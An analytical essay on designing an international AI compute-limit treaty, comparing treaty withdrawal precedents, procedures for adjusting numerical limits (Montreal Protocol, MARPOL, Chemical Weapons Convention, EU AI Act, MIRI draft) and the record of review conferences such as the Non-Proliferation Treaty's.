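Indefinite duration does not reliably keep a powerful state in a treaty. In December 2001 the United States gave Russia six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and it left in June 2002. In February 2019 it gave notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. That withdrawal took effect in August. Neither treaty had an end date, and the United States left both openly, so in the model's terms G was greater than w.

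The ABM case is closer to what a leading AI state might do, because the United States wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Withdrawal had few serious consequences for the United States. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake, but he signed a new nuclear arms treaty with President Bush in May 2002, before the notice period had ended.

In 2019, by contrast, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits, as a note to *Article XV* records. An accusation of cheating lets a departing state shift some of the blame, so the political damage from withdrawing is closer to the damage from letting a treaty lapse. A leading AI state could make a similar accusation, and if inspections were weak, other governments would find it hard to judge whether the accusation was true.

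Two withdrawals can't show how often the drawbacks of leaving keep states in treaties, because a government that considers withdrawing and decides against it may leave no public record. Withdrawal is uncommon overall. In a study of 5,416 multilateral agreements, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%. Some of the withdrawing states were replacing an old treaty with a newer one on the same subject. Most of the agreements restricted their parties much less than a limit on AI would restrict the leading state.

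Powerful states have sometimes left treaties to get better terms. In the mid-1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the World Trade Organization. Helfer argues that this forced developing countries to accept a broad package of obligations that favoured American and European interests. A leading AI state might likewise leave an indefinite treaty and invite the others to join a looser one, so it would not need an end date to force a renegotiation.

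There is less evidence on refusals to extend. New START expired in February 2026, but the parties had already used its only permitted extension, so neither had to refuse another. Russia's vetoes of UN monitoring mandates are a closer comparison, but Russia had to cast them in public, and other governments blamed it for the result. The claim that refusing is easier than withdrawing therefore rests more on what treaties require than on how governments have behaved.

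### Which state would lead

The United States is the most likely leader, but estimates of its lead vary. Epoch AI found that since 2023 US developers had produced every model at the frontier of its capabilities index. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures appear to cover models up to about the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

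Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap in model performance between the United States and China had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%. Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) covers the same finding.

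The sources disagree partly because Epoch AI measures the gap in time, while the Stanford figure is a difference in test performance. If the best score rose by 5% every seven months, a 2.7% lead would equal almost four months. The different units do not explain why one source finds an unbroken American lead and the other finds several changes in who leads. That difference probably reflects their choice of tests.

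Newer data give only a rough indication of the gap between Chinese and US models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this figure compares types of release, not countries. A single new model can also change the apparent gap suddenly, so the blogger scaling01 reports both the current gap and a longer trend in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The blogger doubts that size alone would have made Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, break the trend.

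The state that leads when the parties sign the treaty may not lead when it expires. A lead of four to seven months is short compared with a five-year term, and a compute threshold would make the leader's larger supply of chips less valuable.

#### What each state would want at signing

Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, analyses how states decide what to concede to a rising power. A state that expects to overtake its rival has reason to want an early end date, because it could demand better terms later, but one that expects to fall behind has reason to make exit costly while it still has the influence to insist. Meyer also argues that exit costs are more likely to be low in multilateral treaties than in bilateral ones. A treaty between only China and the United States might therefore have stricter exit terms than one that also included all of NATO.

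If neither state knows which will lead, both may prefer an agreement that is hard to leave. In the earlier example, a leader with a G of 4 gained 2 by refusing to extend. Suppose its refusal leaves the other state worse off by 5. A state with an even chance of leading would then expect to lose 1.5 from the end date, and would want one only if it was more than 71% sure of being the leader. A US government that believes it has a secure seven-month lead might therefore insist on a fixed term, while one that believes the gap has closed has more reason to bind both sides.

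#### If the lead changes hands

The closeness of the race also affects what each state would do at the deadline. Suppose a state expects to gain 20 if it wins a race after the treaty lapses and to lose 12 if its rival wins. With a 50% chance of winning, its G is 4, and it leaves only if the treaty has an end date. With a 60% chance, G is 7.2, and it leaves with or without an end date. With a 40% chance, G is 0.8, and it stays in either case. On these numbers, the end date changes the outcome only when a state's chance of winning is between about 44% and 56%. However, both governments could believe they were ahead, especially if each kept its best models secret, and both might then refuse to extend.

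If China took the lead in the third year of a five-year treaty, the two states' interests in extending it would reverse. The United States might have insisted on the end date to protect its freedom, but it would now need China's consent to an extension. China could refuse, or agree only in return for a higher limit or lighter inspections. An indefinite treaty that was difficult to leave would protect the United States, which had once wanted to avoid such terms.

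A developer outside the treaty could also overtake both members. Scher and colleagues estimate that, if a US-China agreement were not enforced globally, the next closest actor would probably catch up with the two countries in a couple of years, well before a five-year term ended. Both members might then want to be free of the limit, and they could end a fixed-term or an indefinite treaty by mutual consent.

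## Changing the limits without ending the treaty

Parties to an indefinite treaty need a way to replace an outdated compute threshold while the treaty stays in force. At the current pace of algorithmic progress, they would have to do this at least once a year. Several treaties have procedures for such changes, but most take between eight months and two years, and a determined state can often delay them.

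### Articles, annexes and numbers

Drafters usually put a treaty's purpose, basic obligations, governing bodies and exit terms in its main articles, and make these hard to change because a state that joined on those terms would not want other states to rewrite them. They put lists, definitions and inspection procedures in annexes, which the parties can change more easily. Some treaties also let a committee or an official set particular numbers.

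Scher and colleagues put their compute thresholds in the main text of the MIRI draft to make it concrete. They expect that real negotiators might leave such details to annexes or separate agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but each state settles the details with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The procedures for changing a numerical limit differ most in how they treat a party that disagrees. Suppose 33 parties have agreed on a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and all except the leading AI state want to lower it to 3 × 10²³.

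- By *ratified amendment*, each party accepts the lower limit through its own domestic procedure. The leading state can refuse and keep the old limit. If the treaty requires every party to ratify, its refusal blocks the change for everyone.
- By *majority adjustment*, the parties vote, and the result binds all of them. The leading state has to comply or withdraw.
- By *tacit acceptance*, a majority adopts the lower limit, which takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. Under the usual rule, a state that objects is exempt from the change.
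- By *delegation*, the parties give a committee or an official the power to set the limit. The leading state has to comply unless it can veto the decision or find enough votes to overturn it.

In a treaty only between China and the United States, a majority vote gives each a veto. Tacit acceptance and delegation could still help, because they could let the limit change even if one government made no decision.

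### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has no end date, and its parties have tightened its limits many times. *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the procedure. The protocol's secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. To pass by vote, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It then binds every party six months after the official notice, unless the parties choose another date.

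Adjustments take effect faster than amendments. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted one of each in London in June 1990. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991 and bound every party, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The amendment took effect in August 1992, but only for the parties that had ratified it. It took until 2014 for all 197 parties to ratify the protocol's first four amendments, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

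According to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the parties adopted the adjustments on 7 December 1995, the UN sent the official notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August, eight months after adoption. One change cut a figure in the formula for a group of refrigerants from 3.1 to 2.8. Another required developed countries to cut their consumption of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by a quarter from 2001, by half from 2005 and completely from 2010. In 1997 the parties brought the final date forward to 2005.

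A timetable like this would suit a compute threshold. If the treaty cut the limit by two-thirds every year, the cuts would offset a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. The parties would need another vote only if progress turned out faster or slower than expected. A state that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the others to stop the cuts, whereas under a fixed limit it could wait for better algorithms.

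The parties can use the adjustment procedure to change the figures for chemicals that the protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment. They discussed hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment to cover them. They adopted it in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. Under a similar rule, the parties to an AI agreement could quickly lower its limit on training, but would need an amendment to add a limit on the compute used to run models.

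With six months' notice of a proposal, two months of paperwork and a six-month wait, adjusting a limit takes 14 months. In that time, a fixed compute threshold would in effect loosen 3.6-fold if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, or eightfold if it grew sixfold. The parties to an AI agreement could shorten each stage, but they would also have to make adjustments far more often than the parties to the Montreal Protocol have. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from only seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and the last two were 11 years apart.

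The parties have so far settled adjustments by consensus, so the protocol does not show how a powerful state would respond to being outvoted on something important. Restraint also became easier as manufacturers developed substitutes, and no government could gain a military advantage by making more refrigerants. Under the 1987 voting rule, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this consumption requirement with the separate majorities. If an AI agreement copied the older rule but counted chips instead of chemicals, a state with more than half of the parties' chips could block any change by itself.

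### Adding protocols to a framework convention

The Montreal Protocol belongs to a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider this structure for AI. It might bring together states that want rules on the safety of AI models and states that mainly want a share of the benefits. Governments could accept broad commitments first and negotiate specific rules once they knew more about the technology.

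The main drawback of a framework convention with later protocols is delay. The Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention within three years, but that was unusually fast. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. Villalobos and Maas also note that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and the same deadlock is likely to delay the protocols.

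They therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed obligations wherever states already agree and an institution that would verify compliance from the start. It would also list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Similarly, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules on transport in the main treaty and left liability to a protocol.

A deadline for negotiating a protocol doesn't oblige any state to accept the result. A leading AI state could join the convention, take part in the talks on a compute threshold and then refuse to ratify the protocol that contained it, while remaining a party to the convention. Framework conventions are therefore better suited to adding new subjects, such as the sharing of benefits, than to revising a compute threshold that loses its effect within months. A protocol containing such a threshold would still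 need a faster procedure for changing it.

### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

Under the 1960 safety convention of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Several sets of amendments never reached that number, mostly because governments did not get round to accepting them. Under the convention's 1974 replacement, a government that does not respond to an amendment is counted as accepting it.

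The IMO's convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, works similarly. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to an annex and set a deadline for objections at least ten months later. The change counts as accepted unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties that account for at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance, so at least 16 months after adoption. Under the safety convention, the minimum is normally 18 months. Governments adopted new port and ship security rules in December 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

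A party that objects is not bound by the change, but gains little. Other parties must treat its ships no more favourably than their own, so its ships have to meet the new standard whenever they call at those parties' ports. A compute threshold could not be enforced this way, because a state can train a model without sending anything abroad. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets depend on compliance with AI standards, which might discourage objections. However, a state that expected to gain a decisive lead could accept the loss of trade.

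Tacit acceptance also applies only to changes that the parties have already adopted. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a draft set of emissions limits and charges for large ships. It was due to adopt the framework that October as an amendment to MARPOL. Instead, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), members voted to adjourn for a year after a group led by the United States pushed for delay and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against the framework's supporters. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework altogether.

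*IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reported that, after talks in September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of charges. However, the IMO has not yet adopted the Net-Zero Framework. On 30 November, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that the committee would use the day reserved for a vote to continue its ordinary meeting. By 3 December, governments were preparing to reopen key parts of the text, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026).

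PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) notes that the earliest possible adoption is now in 2027 and that the rules would take effect 16 months later, at least three years after the committee approved the draft. The United States has no formal veto at the IMO, but it and its allies have delayed the decision by pressuring other governments before they voted. A leading AI state could similarly pressure the parties to an AI agreement, many of which might depend on it for chips or military protection.

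### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its 2019 update

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Under Article XV, an amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties and fails if any party votes against it. Every party that voted for it must then ratify it. The simpler procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes and all changes to the *schedules*, which list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.

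Under the simplified procedure, the head of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 states, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are told of the approval. The process should take no more than about 14 months. If a party objects, the decision passes to a conference of all the parties, which can approve the change by a two-thirds majority.

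The parties changed the schedules for the first time in 2019. In March 2018 attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent, a type first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the schedules. The Council recommended the change in January 2019, but Russia, which denied any part in the attack, objected in April. In November 2019 the conference approved by consensus both the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's own proposal. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

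The joint proposal took effect after about 20 months. Without Russia's objection, it could have done so around October 2019, about eight months earlier. Russia could not have blocked the change alone, and the delay gave the parties time to agree on a longer list. A similar rule would let a leading AI state delay a new compute threshold but not prevent it.

The delay did little harm because the convention already banned Novichok agents. Its articles prohibit any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it, and the schedules mainly determine what states must declare. Similarly, Article I of the MIRI draft bans the development of superintelligence by any means, and the draft's compute thresholds support that ban. Inspectors can identify a nerve agent in a laboratory, but nobody can reliably tell whether a model trained just below the threshold is a step towards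 superintelligence. An AI agreement would therefore depend much more on setting the right threshold.

### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold that officials can change under delegated powers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer may still train and sell the model but must test it for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence shows that it is just as capable.

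Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold applies throughout the EU without national ratification. As adopted, the Act granted this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically for further five-year periods unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

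The Commission had not changed the threshold when the duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but it had published guidelines the month before on how to count training compute. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Officials can therefore change what a threshold covers by explaining how to measure compute, without changing the number itself.

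The Commission could act faster than the parties to any of the treaties above, but only because EU countries already share a parliament, courts and a long habit of accepting common rules. China and the United States share no such institutions. The EU threshold also matters less to developers than a treaty limit would, because training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations brings extra duties rather than a ban. Governments would examine every change far more closely if the threshold determined which models their companies could train.

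### A thirty-day measure inside the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft also delegates the setting of thresholds to a technical body, but the United States and China can each veto changes through their seats on the Executive Council. The technical body can test models trained within the limits to judge whether the limits are still low enough. It then proposes new thresholds through its head, the Director-General.

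If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a threshold, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can veto that approval.

Suppose a developer finds a much more efficient training method, and the Director-General cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ operations. China wants to keep the lower limit, but the United States does not. If the United States withholds its approval for thirty days, the limit returns to 10²⁴, and ten thousand chips could complete a run of that size in about three days. The treaty has no end date, but the emergency cut does, so either country can veto its renewal. Either can also veto ending the old limit, which stays in force until both agree to replace it.

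The draft also seems to make emergency changes harder to keep in force than routine ones. The technical body can make routine changes subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that they stand if neither country acts, whereas an emergency change ends after thirty days if neither country acts. The text does not specify how long a member has to veto a routine change, or whether the Director-General could reissue an emergency order on day 31, which would make the thirty-day limit largely ineffective.

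If an emergency cut lapsed, either country's inspectors could still block large training runs. Any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. In the example, Chinese inspectors could keep the lower limit in practice by refusing to approve American runs above 3 × 10²³ operations. But American inspectors could refuse Chinese runs in return, and a disagreement over the limit could stop most of the training that the treaty was meant to allow.

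The Director-General's position also depends on the two countries. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for four years, with one possible second term. Either country could therefore block the reappointment of a Director-General who had lowered the limits against its wishes. A single, longer term would give the Director-General less reason to avoid such decisions.

| Procedure | Who can stop a change | Whom it binds | Time taken |
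|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of either group of countries | Every party | About eight months from adoption in 1990–91 and 1995–96 |
| Montreal Protocol, amendment | Each party, for itself | Parties that ratify | About two years for the 1990 amendment |
| MARPOL, tacit acceptance | More than a third of the parties voting, or later a third of all parties or half of world tonnage | Every party that does not object | At least 16 months from adoption |
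| Chemical Weapons Convention, simplified procedure | More than a third of the parties voting, if one party objects | Every party | About 20 months from proposal in 2018–20 |
| EU AI Act, delegation | The Parliament or the Council | Developers that supply the EU | Three to six months for objections; unused by August 2025 |
| MIRI draft, emergency change | The United States or China, after thirty days | Every party | Immediate |

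### Vetoes that freeze an outdated limit

A veto over changes favours whichever state prefers the existing limit. This will often be the state that wants less restraint, because better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less restrictive. That state can reject every proposal to lower the threshold while still publicly supporting the treaty, and after a few years the treaty may restrict very little.

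The MIRI draft's consensus rule prevents a single government from raising the limit, but a fixed limit still loosens as algorithms improve. The draft relies on its ban on algorithmic research to slow this. If the ban reduced the growth of algorithmic efficiency to 1.2-fold a year, a fixed limit would take more than 12 years to loosen tenfold, and a veto on lowering it would do little damage in the meantime. If research continued in secret or abroad, the veto would matter much sooner.

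Drafters could also borrow a rule from the World Trade Organization, which adopts the reports of its dispute panels unless all the members present agree to reject them. Under a similar rule, the Director-General's cut would stand unless both the United States and China rejected it, so the more cautious country could keep it in force alone. A government worried about excessive cuts could ask for a cap on them, such as a threefold reduction in any one year. The United States and China would then agree at signing to a range of possible limits instead of a single number.

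### Rules that a state did not approve

Delegation raises the opposite concern, that officials could make the limits too strict. After a government ratified a limit of 10²⁴ operations, officials could reduce it to 10²³ and force the country's companies to cancel projects they had started lawfully. Scher and colleagues give the Council a veto partly because overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

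The usual reply is that the state approved the procedure when it joined. This is more convincing if the treaty sets boundaries that a legislature can examine in advance, such as a lowest permitted limit and the evidence that officials must publish before a cut. But domestic courts may not accept the argument. In 2006 a US appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. It warned that treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about handing legislative power to an international body. Congress could reduce this problem by passing a law requiring regulators to apply any new threshold within an agreed range.

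A state that disliked a delegated decision could also leave the treaty, if the exit terms made that easy. But a leading state would probably refuse to join without a veto over the limits if leaving meant surrendering its chips, as in the MIRI draft. Drafters who make withdrawal harder should expect leading states to demand more control over changes to the limits.

The United States and China might find it easier to give up their veto only over reductions in the limit. A limit that is too loose does more lasting harm than one that is too strict, so the treaty could let either country keep a lower limit in force for a year but require both to agree before the limit rises above the level they first accepted.

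## Review conferences without expiry

A state that benefits from an outdated limit has no reason to propose a new one. A *review conference*, a meeting at which the parties assess a treaty, sets a date for discussing the limit whether or not that state wants to. The treaty stays in force even if the conference ends in disagreement. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held six reviews since they made it permanent in 1995, and failed to agree on a final text at four of them.

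### What the review clauses require

Most review clauses are short. They set a date and a broad subject and leave the parties to work out what the meeting should produce.

| Treaty | When the parties meet | What they review | Rule for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, Article XXI | After eight years, or when a party's security is affected by changed circumstances | Changes needed because of technical and scientific developments | Amendment by mutual agreement |
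| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VIII | After five years, then at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Whether the treaty's purposes and provisions are being realised | None stated |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XII | After five years, or earlier if a majority asks | The same, taking account of new science and technology | None stated |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XIV | Every five years | The treaty in general | None stated |

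The Non-Proliferation Treaty required only one review. The 1995 package made later reviews a fixed commitment. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary* that the treaty also does not require a written outcome, although every conference has tried to agree on one by consensus. Delegations begin with three to five days of general statements, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. Three main committees then divide up the subjects, and one of them handles disarmament.

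The parties decide by consensus out of habit, although the conference's rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, after a 48-hour delay. They have never adopted a final document by such a vote, probably because a text passed over the objections of Russia or the United States would have little influence on either country.

An agreed document can affect how the treaty is interpreted, though it does not amend it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its interpretation, and of later practice that shows such agreement. According to the UN record, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, discussed in 2014 how decisions at a conference of the parties could have this effect. Under an AI treaty, an agreed statement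 that "training" includes later fine-tuning could settle a dispute, while a vague call for progress would add little. If a conference agrees on nothing, the treaty and any earlier understandings remain unchanged.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995

| Conference | Agreed final document | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | No | Indefinite extension and the accompanying package |
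| 2000 | Yes | 13 practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the 13 steps and the Middle East; only a technical report |
| 2010 | Yes | An action plan, including 22 actions on disarmament |
| 2015 | No | The United States opposed plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia opposed references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine |
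| 2026 | No | Iran and the United States disagreed over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme |

The 2010 conference succeeded partly because of an unusual format. Hartwell and Spilman describe how the parties agreed on the action plan but left the review of past performance to the conference president, who recorded their disagreements in 122 paragraphs. In 1985, the parties had also saved a final declaration by moving the most divisive issues into a separate text.

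The most recent conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran earlier that year. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, shortened the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The drafters also dropped a call for a successor to New START, along with references to North Korea and Zaporizhzhia.

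The final draft still contained a sentence that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided he did not have consensus and never put the text forward for adoption. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming the failure on the sentence about Iran obscures how weak the draft was. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts some of the blame on the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

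The deadlock also blocked a useful reform. Under the draft, the nuclear powers would have had to discuss their national reports with the other parties, in person, at the next conference. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but China and Russia objected to taking one part out of the package, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

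### A failed conference and a failing treaty

All parties remained bound by their obligations after the 2026 failure, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed. Viet nevertheless called a third failure in a row "disastrous", and the US representative suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) said that the treaty continues, but with less legitimacy.

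The final documents of review conferences are a poor guide to what states do next. The 1990 conference failed to agree on one, yet China and France joined the treaty two years later. In 2000 the parties agreed on the 13 steps, including preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty 19 months later. Hartwell and Spilman cite the diplomat Henrik Salander, who saw little correlation between the agreed documents and later events, and they note that the nuclear powers have often reinterpreted or ignored what they accepted.

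Compliance and membership are better measures of a treaty's health than whether its review conferences adopt a final document. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let international inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. That would be a serious problem even if the conference had adopted a final document. Repeated failures to agree may still do harm over time if governments conclude that others have stopped taking their promises seriously, but this harm is hard to separate from the harm done by the broken promises.

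### Information without verification

Reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have achieved more in some respects, because the original treaty left so much out. The treaty has no inspectors and did not require states to report on their laboratories. At the second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed on *confidence-building measures*, under which they would exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the exchange to vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. States are not legally bound to submit these reports, and for most of the measures' history fewer than half of the parties did so in any given year.

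The 1991 conference also asked experts to study how states could verify compliance. This led to negotiations on a binding protocol, which began in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. At the review conference that December, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. In 2002 they settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects. In 2022 the ninth review conference set up a working group on ways to strengthen the convention, including verification, but the convention still has no inspectors.

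Reviews can therefore start work on a missing part of a treaty but can't make a powerful state accept the result. They also deal poorly with suspected violations. During the first review, in March 1980, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the conference adopted its final declaration by consensus. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

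A consensus rule makes this almost inevitable, since the accused state can veto any finding against it. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, however, voted on its finding against Iran, so the finding did not depend on the 2026 conference.

### What happened when a date mattered

Washington and Moscow reviewed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty every few years, but they did most of the detailed work in a standing commission that met at least twice a year. At the first review, in 1977, they agreed that the treaty was working well. At the third, in 1988, they could not agree on a joint statement, and the United States issued its own that called a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk a significant violation. In 1989, the Soviet government promised to dismantle the radar, but the United States had complained about it since 1983 and had tied new arms agreements to its removal, so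 the review was at most one source of pressure among several.

A 1974 protocol did attach one practical right to the review years. It limited each country to one missile defence site, but allowed each to move its site once to the other location the treaty permitted. A country could give notice of the move only in a year when a review was due. Neither country used this right, but it shows that a review date can let one side change something without the other's consent.

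The clearest success was the review of the Washington Naval Treaty. It was due soon after August 1931, eight years after the treaty took effect, and the drafters expected warship technology to have changed by then. In October 1929 Britain invited the other four powers to meet early, partly to settle the questions Article XXI had left for 1931. At the London conference of 1930, all five agreed to put off building replacement battleships until the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the original treaty had not done.

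The governments had a strong reason to agree in 1930. The 1922 treaty had halted most battleship construction for about ten years, and without a new agreement they could have started building expensive replacements in 1931. In 1927, when no such deadline was near, the same three countries had failed to agree on cruisers at a conference in Geneva. The deadline was not the only cause of the 1930 agreement, since a new British government and better relations with the United States also helped. France and Italy refused to accept the new cruiser limits.

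### Do reviews force anyone to reconsider?

Some participants and scholars think the Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews lost much of their force after the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) collects their views. Adlan Margoev, a Russian researcher, considers what would have happened at the 2022 review conference if the nuclear powers had needed every other party's consent to extend the treaty for another 25 years. He doubts that Western delegates would have pushed so readily for language they knew Russia would reject. Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian foreign minister, thinks rolling 25-year terms would have kept the parties under constant pressure, and calls the indefinite extension a big mistake.

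Margoev's example exaggerates the pressure, because Article X.2 required only a majority. Jeffrey Knopf, an American scholar writing in the same collection, draws the opposite lesson from a similar thought experiment. He believes that if the parties had extended the treaty for only 25 years in 1995, they would not have extended it again, and the world might now have no such treaty. A vote on whether to keep the treaty would have made failure more serious, but governments might still have failed.

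States without nuclear weapons have also applied pressure in other ways. Robert Einhorn, a former US official, notes that some have made their support for stronger inspections conditional on more disarmament. This gives them some influence without endangering the treaty, but it weakens inspections that many of them need for their own security.

Some evidence is more favourable to reviews. In 2026, supporters of the ban on nuclear tests resisted US attempts to delete support for it from the draft. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* argues that most non-nuclear states' willingness to accept a heavily diluted text shows how much they still value the treaty. Even conferences that fail can produce agreed paragraphs, as committees did in 1980 and 1990, and negotiators can return to these later. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, also sees strong support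 for the treaty in governments' statements, but weak follow-through.

Reviews seem most useful for collecting information, clarifying terms and preparing changes that the parties already broadly want. They put little pressure on a state that prefers the status quo, because the status quo continues if the conference fails.

### The MIRI draft's conference

Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, a review conference would assess whether the agreement's purposes and provisions are being realised, which is almost the same task the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its own conference. The Executive Council would invite every party. The conference could not itself change the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose to hold it every three years instead of five because AI changes quickly, and they add that the interval may need to be even shorter.

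*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a conference at least once a year, with possible changes to the compute thresholds on the agenda. Yearly meetings would suit the pace of algorithmic progress better, but the draft only has the parties discuss such changes. Since 1995, two of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's six review conferences have agreed on a text. If annual conferences agreed on a new limit at the same rate, and each result were independent, any three in a row would have about a 30% chance of all failing. The limit would then go unrevised for longer than the MIRI draft's three-year interval.

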